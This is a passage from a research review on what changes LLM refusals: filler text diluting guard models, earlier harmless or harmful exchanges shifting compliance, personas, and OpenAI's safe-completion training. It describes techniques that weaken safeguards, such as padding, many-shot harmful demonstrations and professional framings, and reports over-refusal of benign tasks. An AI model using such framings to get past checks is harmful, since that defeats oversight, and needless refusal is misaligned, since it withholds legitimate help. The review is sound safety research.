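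As the lists grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences (lower recall), and a smaller share of the sentences they picked were harmful (lower precision). The fall in recall is the better evidence for dilution, because precision would fall even if the models judged every sentence as before. Suppose a model finds 80% of 20 harmful sentences and wrongly picks 20% of the harmless ones. Increasing the number of harmless sentences from 20 to 180 would lower its precision from 80% (16 of 20 picks) to 31% (16 of 52).

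The share of sentences the models picked stayed close to the true share of harmful ones, even as they became worse at identifying which sentences were harmful. When they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged too many. Llama 3 found 89% of the hateful sentences in one dataset, but fewer than half of the sentences it flagged were hateful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many harmful sentences to expect but doesn't provide enough evidence about each one.

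A model asked to list every harmful sentence has a harder task than a guard, which only has to detect one. A chat model may be able to refuse after detecting that some harm is present, even if it cannot locate it. The lists were also random collections of social media posts and comments, so no sentence was a request the model might carry out.

Other evidence suggests that harmless text can change a guard's judgements for reasons that have little to do with how much of the input is harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added retrieved Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions and tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. Adding five passages changed an average of 11% of the judgements, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

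A single passage caused most of these changes, and adding more had little further effect except in Llama Guard 4. Under the invented example's assumptions, a 20-token question would receive 62% of the attention next to one 250-token passage but 24% next to five, so dilution should have kept increasing. The sharp change after the first passage fits better with the guards reacting to an unfamiliar format, in which instructions and reference text surround the question.

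### From guard models to chat models

A guard model that misses harmful text in a long input labels the input safe. A chat model has to write a reply, and to write a harmful one it usually has to find and understand the harmful request. If dilution hid the request completely, the model would answer something else. Dilution can therefore cause harmful compliance only if the model attends to the request enough to carry it out but not enough to refuse it.

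This may be why most chat models in Fu and colleagues' test still responded safely to harmful requests stated openly in long unrelated text, while the guards in *LongGuard* missed three-quarters of harmful passages in inputs of roughly similar length. The final question in Fu and colleagues' test asked the model to combine the information in the text, which directed it to the harmful request. Most of the chat models were also much larger than the guards. Dilution might explain why Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, but nobody has measured its attention.

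Dilution also predicts that padding can only reduce refusals, but Hadeliya and colleagues found that it made one agent refuse less and another refuse more. Nor does dilution explain why related text would do more damage than unrelated text of the same length. In the chat models that Nawal and colleagues tested, on-topic pages led to more harmful answers than off-topic ones. For the guards, however, filler related to the harmful passage raised detection by 2 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that it keeps the guard sensitive to the risky subject.

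Another step between attention and refusal is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the second part of each layer, which processes each token separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their released chat versions, whose training differed by developer. Information about harm was easier to read from what attention added to the activations than from what the MLPs added, especially in the early layers. The push towards words of refusal came mainly from the MLPs, mostly in the late layers.

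Post-training strengthened this push in all 18 pairs without making harm consistently easier to detect. When Weng and colleagues altered attention in earlier layers, the refusal signal changed. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change, more than restoring later attention did. Attention therefore affects refusal partly through what the MLPs do with the information it brings, so a fall in attention alone does not show whether the model will still refuse. The study did not test long inputs.

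Some evidence links attention to failed refusals more directly. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) reports that attention to a harmful request falls as jailbreaks succeed in four chat models, and that sharpening attention restores some resistance. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that longer harmless reasoning lowers reasoning models' attention to the harmful part of a prompt relative to the rest. Both studies used prompts designed to defeat refusal, which may do more than dilute the request, so their results may not apply to ordinary harmless text.

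A model may pay less attention to harmful text while reasoning without paying less attention to it when deciding whether to refuse. In six Qwen reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found that harm became harder to detect in the activations during the reasoning, then easier again just before the answer began. The push towards refusal was weak throughout the reasoning and appeared just before the answer. To find out whether ordinary filler weakens refusal by drawing attention away from the request, researchers would need to track a chat model's attention to an openly stated harmful request as the filler grows, then test whether restoring that attention restores the refusal.

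## How earlier harmless exchanges affect later refusals

A pupil might ask an assistant for a forged sick note after getting its help with an essay and a revision timetable. These earlier exchanges lengthen the prompt, as filler does, but they also contain the assistant's replies. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly could use those replies as evidence of how the assistant behaves in this conversation. Twenty helpful answers in a row might then make another more likely, whatever the pupil asks for next.

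### Examples as evidence

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, attributed this ability to pretraining on long, coherent documents. A model can better predict the next word of such a document if it infers the concept that runs through it. Given a prompt with several examples, the model likewise infers the concept they share and continues in line with it.

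For two competing concepts, c and c′, Bayes' rule gives the odds after the model has read a context x:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the odds before any examples. The second is the evidence, which compares how well each concept predicts the context.

Let c be an assistant that answers everything, and c′ one that answers harmless requests but refuses harmful ones. Both would help with the essay, so that exchange has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the odds of c over c′ roughly unchanged. In this simple version of the account, harmless exchanges therefore give the model no evidence about whether the assistant refuses harmful requests. But if c would answer a request for a forgery 99% of the time and c′ only 3%, one such answer multiplies the odds of c by 33.

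Real models change more gradually than that. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used a formula in which each further example counts for less:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the value of that evidence declines. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the probability of the new behaviour rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, from 2% with no examples to 12% after 16, 50% after 64 and 88% after 144.

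Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula mainly to Llama 3.1 8B (SFT and DPO), using examples in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in keeping with a personality such as narcissism. They also steered the model's activations, which in their account changes the prior. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The questions were about personality and did not test refusal.

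A good fit also does not prove that a model performs Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian curve with three others on small models trained on artificial data. All four fitted the full results about equally well, but when fitted to only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian curve predicted the rest best.

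### What compliant exchanges could teach

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested directly whether harmless exchanges count as evidence. They gave models conversations that mixed two kinds of earlier exchange. In a harmless one, the assistant answers an ordinary request, and in a harmful one, it answers a request it should refuse. Another model had written all the answers. With N_b harmless and N_h harmful exchanges, the researchers considered three hypotheses about the probability of complying with a new harmful request:

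- Under the total-count hypothesis, the probability depends only on N_b + N_h. The model learns that the assistant complies, and it makes no difference with what.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, it depends only on N_h, as in the example of the two assistants.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, it depends on both numbers separately, and harmless exchanges may push it up or down.

The tests used 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Each request was paired with two random draws of earlier exchanges, giving 2,808 evaluation points per condition. A guard model labelled the replies, and any reply other than a refusal counted as compliance, whether or not it was useful.

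The four models were Llama 3.1 8B; OLMo 3.1 32B, trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a rule can check; and the released versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, each with its developer's own mix of training. Results from these models don't isolate the effect of RLHF, which Dai and Patel leave to future work.

The first experiment fixed the total number of exchanges, at between 4 and 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. If only the total number mattered, compliance should have stayed level. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma it generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. The examples hardly affected GPT-OSS. Its differences were significant at four of the six totals when the harmless exchanges came from general conversation, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of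 harmful requests. The paper's conclusion that all the models distinguish harmful from harmless examples is therefore much less well supported for GPT-OSS.

### The effect on the odds of compliance

Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful exchanges at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones before them, and fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

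Assuming natural logarithms, adding N_b harmless exchanges multiplies the odds of compliance by (N_b + 1)^β₂, so adding 31 multiplies them by 32^β₂. If only harmful exchanges matter, β₂ is zero and harmless ones don't change the odds.

| Model | Compliance with no earlier exchanges | β₂ | Odds multiplied by, with 31 harmless exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
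| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

For Gemma, 31 harmless exchanges roughly halve the odds of compliance, which would lower a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. For GPT-OSS, they raise the odds by about 12%, which would raise a rate of 10% to 11%. The regression had about 42,000 data points, so even an effect this small could be statistically significant. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the first harmless exchange changes the odds by the same factor as going from 15 exchanges to 31.

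Dai and Patel call the negative effect "dilution", in which harmless exchanges make the model safer by weakening the influence of harmful examples. Dilution with filler has nearly the opposite effect, since it can make a model less safe.

Why should harmless exchanges make a model refuse more, when the simple Bayesian account gives them no weight? Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer a "helpful and harmless" assistant from them, and that this strengthens refusal. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula offers another possibility. If the discount depends on the total number of examples, the evidence from the harmful ones is proportional to

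N_h / (N_h + N_b)^α

With α = 0.5, adding 32 harmless exchanges to 32 harmful ones would cut that evidence by 29%. Bigelow and colleagues did not mix examples this way, so this is only an extension of their formula.

The two explanations make different predictions. A discount can weaken the effect of harmful examples, but it cannot reduce compliance below its level with no examples. Yet after 48 harmless and 16 harmful exchanges in random order, Llama complied with 15.8% of requests, less than half its rate with no earlier exchanges. Something in those conversations made Llama more cautious, despite the 16 harmful examples. The cause may have been the harmless answers or the length and form of a long conversation, which the study could not separate without a neutral filler control. Gemma's compliance with the same mixture ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on the order, so a discount could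 explain its results.

The subject of the harmless exchanges seemed to matter little. Dai and Patel repeated the test of how the share of harmful exchanges affects refusals, using harmless requests that look suspicious and harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure of harmful prompts. The trends were the same as with general conversation.

### The most recent exchanges count most

In the main tests, the harmful exchanges always came right before the new request. Dai and Patel also tried other orders, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless exchanges. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful exchanges came last, less when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and least when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Moving the harmful exchanges from the end to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order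 made almost no difference in GPT-OSS.

The first and middle positions gave nearly the same result, so the result seems to depend on whether harmful examples are close to the new request, not on exactly how far back they are. The simplest form of Bayes' rule does not predict this effect of order, because the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Xie and colleagues also found that order mattered in their small models. A Bayesian account can allow for this by giving recent examples more weight, but this weighting is an added assumption.

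Another experiment shows that a model can learn from earlier exchanges and still refuse. Dai and Patel began every earlier answer with the same neutral label. When Llama refused the new request, it still copied the label 87% of the time. Gemma almost never copied the label when it refused, though it sometimes did when it complied. Gemma's refusals seem to drop the whole pattern of the earlier answers, including their format.

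### Before and after preference optimisation

Dai and Patel repeated the regression on the versions of OLMo that Ai2 published at different stages of training.

| OLMo 3.1 32B after | β₂ | Odds multiplied by, with 31 harmless exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Final reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |

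After supervised fine-tuning, earlier harmless exchanges made compliance with harmful requests more likely, as if any kind of helpfulness encouraged further helpfulness. This effect disappeared after DPO. The final stage lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

Unless the DPO data contained many long conversations with mixed examples, this is evidence that preference optimisation can generalise to a kind of context that its data did not cover. This is possibly because DPO's comparisons show the model what separates a good reply from a bad one, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it mostly helpful replies to imitate. Xue and colleagues saw a somewhat similar contrast in the other direction, when refusal spread to school arithmetic after SFT but not after PPO.

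The comparison covers one model family, and Ai2 applied DPO after SFT using different data, so the change could come from the data or the additional training rather than the DPO algorithm. Preference optimisation also does not always bring β₂ to zero, since Llama 3.1 8B went through DPO too and has a clearly negative coefficient.

DPO did not remove the influence of harmful examples either, as the finished OLMo model still complied more when their share grew. Arora and colleagues found a similar result when they fitted their Bayesian curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chat training, with harmful examples in the prompt. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to pick that behaviour up from examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it had changed b but not γ, so enough examples could still overcome it. In toy models, small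 amounts of SFT likewise changed mostly the prior, and larger models needed more training before examples stopped bringing back the suppressed behaviour.

### Conversations without harmful examples

Every context in Dai and Patel's regression contains at least eight answered harmful requests. A negative β₂ therefore shows that harmless exchanges counteract harmful ones, but not how an ordinary conversation affects refusal. When they varied the share of harmful exchanges, they included conversations with only harmless ones, but they did so to compare mixtures, not to compare a harmless conversation with no earlier conversation.

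Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how a single harmless exchange affects later refusals. He tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, with whatever training and filters their developers had applied. Each of the 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about a real institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. In one condition, the model first answered a factual question on the same subject, such as what "safety culture" means in aviation.

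That one exchange made all nine models less willing to give the opinion. Compliance fell by an average of 17.8 percentage points. It dropped from 29% to 11% in Claude Opus 5, from 59% to 41% in GPT-5.6 sol and from 25% to 1% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A blunt personal verdict may look out of place right after a factual answer. But for requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, an earlier harmless exchange made little difference or slightly raised compliance. Neither test covered clearly harmful requests, and both used harmless exchanges on a related subject.

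Jordan's results also show that refusing one request can make a model either less or more likely to answer the next. After refusing an unrelated, more extreme request, five of the nine models became significantly less likely to give the opinion. But Claude Opus 5 became 16.8 points more likely to give it, and Claude Opus 4.5 became 10.7 points more likely.

Some evidence suggests that a little harmless conversation changes little when a later request is openly harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses an internal signal to detect requests a model should refuse, and one earlier harmless exchange on the same subject lowered the detection rate only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

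In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested far longer conversations. They held harmless dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven released models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families, then asked the models the harmful and harmless questions in XSTest. Some dialogues consisted of ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip or finding a recipe, and others were interviews with the model. In most of the dialogues, the system prompt told the model to play a fictional character, such as a vampire.

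At the start, models playing a character refused fewer harmful questions than the same models without one, but as the dialogue went on they refused almost as many. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation weakens the influence of the character description, which had lowered safety, so the model returns to its default behaviour. The interviews also made models refuse more harmless questions. After 102 rounds in character, Gemma 3 27B refused a question about how to stage a massacre for a television programme, which it had answered at the start.

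In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, under an instruction meant to defeat refusal, long runs of harmless questions and answers weakened refusal in Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did. Harmless exchanges may reinforce whatever the rest of the context establishes, or they may weaken refusal by making the input longer, but the study does not separate these explanations.

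The kind of conversation may matter more than the number of exchanges. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied released chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found a direction in their activations that separates the usual assistant character from others. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to defeat their training.

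Such drift could affect refusal. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned the model one of 275 roles, then asked it an unrelated question followed by a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the role instruction was still in the prompt when the model answered the harmful question, so it could have caused both the drift and the harmful answer.

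The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of each reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If refusal follows the same pattern, the wording of a request should matter more than an emotional conversation an hour earlier.

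## When context should change the answer

Much of the evidence so far comes from tests that count it as a failure when added text stops a model from refusing. That is fair when the added text is a pupil's geography homework, which has no bearing on who is asking or why. But some context is real information about the person asking, and a model that refuses less with that information may be making a better decision.

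### Weighing benefit against misuse

Let B be the expected benefit of an answer, p the probability that the person asking would misuse it, and H the harm if they did. A simple decision rule is to answer when

B > pH

B and H should include only what the answer adds. If the same instructions are in every library, both are small.

In an invented example, 5% of the people who ask an assistant how to open a certain kind of lock without its key are burglars. An answer has a benefit of 10, and misuse would do harm of 300 in the same units. The expected harm is 0.05 × 300 = 15, which is more than the benefit, so the assistant should refuse.

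Some people also state a purpose, such as being locked out of their own home. If 60% of honest askers do this and 50% of burglars do, the probability that someone who states a purpose is a burglar is

p = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 4.2%

The claim barely lowers the probability because burglars make it almost as often as honest people. A credential the company has verified, such as a locksmith's licence, is much stronger evidence. If 60% of honest askers have one and 1% of burglars do, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

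| What the model knows | Probability of a burglar | Expected harm of answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the request | 5% | 15 |
| The person states a purpose | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| The person has a verified licence | 0.09% | 0.26 |
| The person could have verified a licence but did not | 11.5% | 34.6 |

With a benefit of 10, only the licence justifies answering. The stated purpose would change the decision only if the harm were between 200 and 238, while the licence would change it for any harm between 200 and about 11,400.

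The last row shows a drawback of verification. Once most honest people have a licence on file, the 40% who don't look more suspicious than before. If the harm were 100, the model should answer everyone when it knows only the request, but refuse people without a licence once it can check for one.

A stated purpose can also lose its value as evidence as burglars learn that it works. If 90% of them gave one, p would rise to 7.3%, and stating a purpose would be a reason for suspicion. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that professional contexts such as chemistry can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests in the same field, and safety-research contexts can do so across all categories of harm.

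### Severe harm and complete invariance

A verified credential does not justify every answer. If the question concerned a dangerous pathogen and misuse would do harm of 20,000, the expected harm from answering a verified asker would still be about 17.5, so the model should refuse. If stolen accounts raised the share of malicious people who pass verification from 1% to 2%, the expected harm would roughly double.

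Ignoring context would also be a mistake. If 1,000 people ask about the lock and 50 of them are burglars, answering everyone brings a benefit of 10,000 and harm of 15,000, a net loss of 5,000. Refusing everyone produces no benefit or harm. Answering only people with a verified licence means about 570 answers, of which an average of 0.5 go to burglars, for a net gain of about 5,550. A model that must treat all three kinds of prompt alike cannot achieve that gain.

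This limits the use of Wang and colleagues' anchored penalty, which trains a model to respond the same way to every version of a request. The penalty suits the homework example, but in the licence example it would remove a distinction the model needs. Stated purposes are the hard case because their value as evidence depends on who tends to state them, and a model cannot work that out from one conversation.

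### Partial answers

As a third option, the model could give a general answer, such as how a locksmith would approach the job and what proof of residence to have ready. Suppose this answer has a benefit of 6 and, if misused, a harm of 20. The table shows each answer's benefit minus its expected harm, with refusal scored as zero.

| What the model knows | Full answer | General answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
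| Only the request | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| The person states a purpose | −2.6 | 5.2 |
| The person has a verified licence | 9.7 | 6.0 |

The general answer is best for anyone whose probability of being a burglar is between about 1.4% and 30%. That range includes people who state a purpose and people who don't, so the model no longer has to judge whether a stated purpose is true. Context still matters, since a licensed locksmith should get the full answer.

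### OpenAI's safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its models to choose among such answers. Earlier models had learned which prompts to answer and which to refuse. The new training is based on whether the output is safe.

The method is meant for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy is needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing a public celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with refusal training, two versions of a detailed question on the subject. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded a little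 more suspiciously.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. The developers discard unsafe answers, remove the policy from the prompt, and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy. It learns to answer directly, give a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or refuse and offer alternatives.

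In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how safe a response is under the policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

The reward is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, so a severe violation, with s = 0, gets no reward however helpful it is. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safe that serves the user's needs. For example, with invented scores, a detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, a flat refusal with h = 0.05 and s = 1 gets 0.05, and a general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. As in RLHF, the method uses reinforcement learning with reward models, but its safety score measures compliance with a written policy rather than people's preferences between answers.

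In principle, this makes refusal less sensitive to framing. Dangerous instructions are dangerous under either wording of the firework question, so they should get a low safety score both times. But the reward models take the prompt as input along with the response, so framing could still affect their scores.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The old policy was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would make a harmful act materially easier. This is close to counting only the harm an answer adds. Obvious intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

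Unlike the decision rule, the reward does not distinguish a catastrophic answer from any other clear violation, because s cannot fall below zero. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 and, given what the model knows, an 80% chance of s = 1 and a 20% chance of s = 0. Its expected reward is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.6 for a general answer, whether the worst outcome is a burgled shed or an epidemic. Developers would have to account for severity elsewhere, for example with a stricter policy on biology.

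### Comparison with refusal training

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than safety training. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts that ChatGPT users had written on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded the responses.

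In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two groups, apart from a small drop on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Safe responses also became more helpful. On malicious prompts, the controlled model gained more than one point on a four-point scale, while the gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small. On this scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. The new training rewards explanations and alternatives, so the model could raise its score this much on malicious prompts just by refusing politely and adding suggestions.

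Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

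The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, so GPT-5 Thinking may be safer in biology more because of its other improvements than because of safe completions.

### Testing the same task with different intents

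*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a later, harder test of whether models give the right amount of help. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. It tests 20 models as released, with whatever training each developer had used.

Uppaal and colleagues also multiplied safety, scored as 0 or 1, by helpfulness. On dual-use prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, scored highest at 0.63, against an average of 0.48. This result only modestly supports safe-completion training, because GPT-5.4 also wrote the prompts and the models differ in many other ways.

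On average, models responded safely to every wording of a dual-use prompt in only 53% of the sets, unsafely to every wording in 21%, and safely to some wordings but not others in 25%. Some of that variation may be chance, because fifteen of the models ran at their default settings, under which the same prompt can get different answers. Repeating each wording several times would have been a useful control.

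Uppaal and colleagues sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Their most important result for safe completions concerns general answers.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

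General answers were no safer than direct ones. They could omit step-by-step instructions and still reveal a weak point or explain how something works. In the lock example, an overview of how such locks fail might help a burglar, while advice on proving residence to a locksmith would not. The comparison does not prove that changing the question makes a response safer, because models may give general answers mostly to the riskiest prompts. The automatic harm scores were also rough. On dual-use prompts, they differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 between human raters.

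To find out why models gave unsafe responses, the researchers showed each model the same prompts again and asked whether an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often recognised that a prompt called for limits it had not kept to in its answer, so better recognition of risk would not fix all of its failures.

Safe completion seems to be much rarer when a request includes an image. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family had the highest average safe-completion rate among the vision-language models it tested, at only 7.9%.

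### What later models have done with the method

OpenAI has kept the method since introducing it with GPT-5. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) as largely the same. In October 2026, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* still grouped the results for GPT-6.1 Terra under "Safe Completions".

The term has become broader, however. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI defines the safe completion rate as the share of responses and actions that its policies do not disallow. A flat refusal counts toward this rate, so the rate alone does not show whether a model gives useful partial answers. OpenAI reports unnecessary refusals separately. It also applies the idea to agents, whose actions must be safe as well as their final messages.

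On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and avoided refusing 97.8% of benign ones, down from 98.9%. SecureBio's outside test of the model with its safeguards found larger changes. Refusals of requests that SecureBio wanted refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while the share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

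OpenAI now also uses information about who is asking, much as in the lock example. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. In cybersecurity, that boundary rules out most dual-use help. A programme called Daybreak Blue instead gives selected organisations more access for defensive security work. With this access, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for demonstrations that a software flaw is exploitable, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on a client's systems. Even then, the model fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. These tests measure the combined effect of OpenAI's safeguards, so they do not show how much the model's own refusals changed.

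OpenAI acknowledges that judging each output also has a limit, because someone can combine permissible answers from different sessions or accounts into a harmful plan. The company therefore monitors patterns of use across an account as well.

### Learning from reframed answers

The safer responses in *OpenSafeIntent* answered a different question from the one the user asked. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained released chat models to do this using supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers, not RLHF. They call the method self-reframing distillation.

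The model first rewrites a sensitive prompt to keep a plausible legitimate need and remove the harmful part. It then revises its original answer to meet that need. A judge model compares the two answers, and the researchers keep the revised one only if it is more helpful. Finally, they train the model to give the revised answer to the original prompt, so it no longer needs the rewriting step.

The guidelines for rewriting draw on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and on Joel Feinberg's view that no restriction should go further than necessary. They also require the model to assume that the user means well. This resembles setting p to zero in the decision rule, and it is reasonable only if a malicious user could do little harm with the revised answer.

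Llama 3.1 8B originally refused a question about the typical fashion sense of a racial group because of concerns about stereotyping. With SHARD, it gave an overview of cultural dress with suitable caveats. Such refusals may come from the training cues that cause over-refusal, and a revised answer shows the model what to do instead.

The judge found Llama 3.1 8B's answers after training more helpful than its old ones in 89.7% of comparisons and less helpful in 9.1%. Training on answers revised by a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, worked slightly less well, with new answers judged more helpful in 83.4% of comparisons and less helpful in 16.3%. Four of the other six models also improved significantly, but the two Mistral models did not.

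The judge rated the old and new answers equally harmless in nearly every comparison. This is weak evidence of safety, because both answers could be harmful or the judge could be insensitive. A separate guard model gave better evidence, labelling 91.5% to 100% of the new answers safe, depending on the model and test.

The gains depended more on revising the answers than on rewriting the prompts. When Manoranjan and colleagues skipped prompt rewriting for Qwen3.5 27B, 70.3% of its answers on one test were still better than the originals, compared with 68.9% for the full method. Without the revision step, only 20.9% were better and 76.0% were worse.

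Before the final training step, the researchers also compared the revised answers with the originals by prompt severity. The revised answers were no more helpful for harmless prompts. For the most harmful prompts, where the original was usually a refusal, they were more helpful in 63% of comparisons and less helpful in 21%. The method does the most good on these prompts if the user has a legitimate need, but they are also the prompts for which the assumption of good intent is least likely to be true.

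### Personas and paraphrases

Some context changes refusals without changing either the benefit of an answer or the risk of misuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open chat models to label texts as a certain kind of person would, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. They used 15 such personas, nine wordings and three harmless tasks: rating how offensive a text is, rating how polite it is, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the models were Llama 2 versions trained with RLHF, and the others were trained with their developers' own mixes of methods.

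Refusal rates averaged 14.7% on the offensiveness task, 5.6% on the politeness task and 1.4% on the logical task. Adding a persona raised the rate in most models. On the offensiveness task, it rose from almost zero to 17% for Qwen1.5-32B and from about 9% to 23% for Llama 3 8B. Rates also varied by persona. Averaged across models and tasks, they were 14.7% when the persona was a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. Differences in the risk of misuse cannot explain this gap, because the persona is a point of view the model has to take and gives no evidence about the user.

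Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. But an average over 16 models can hide large effects of wording in some of them. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely. These made up about a third of the prompts, so they account for nearly all of its 17% average refusal rate, and it almost never refused when told to give only a label. The same calculation gives a similar result for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama 2 models, by contrast, refused less often than their average when they could answer freely.

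The refusal counts may be somewhat too high, because the study counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal. Some prompts asked whether a certain person would choose a label, and "No" could be an answer to those. The models are also fairly old and small. Newer Llama and Qwen versions hardly ever refused these tasks, but Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma models, so newer generations do not always produce fewer false refusals of this kind.

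## Whether training on reasons carries further than training on refusals

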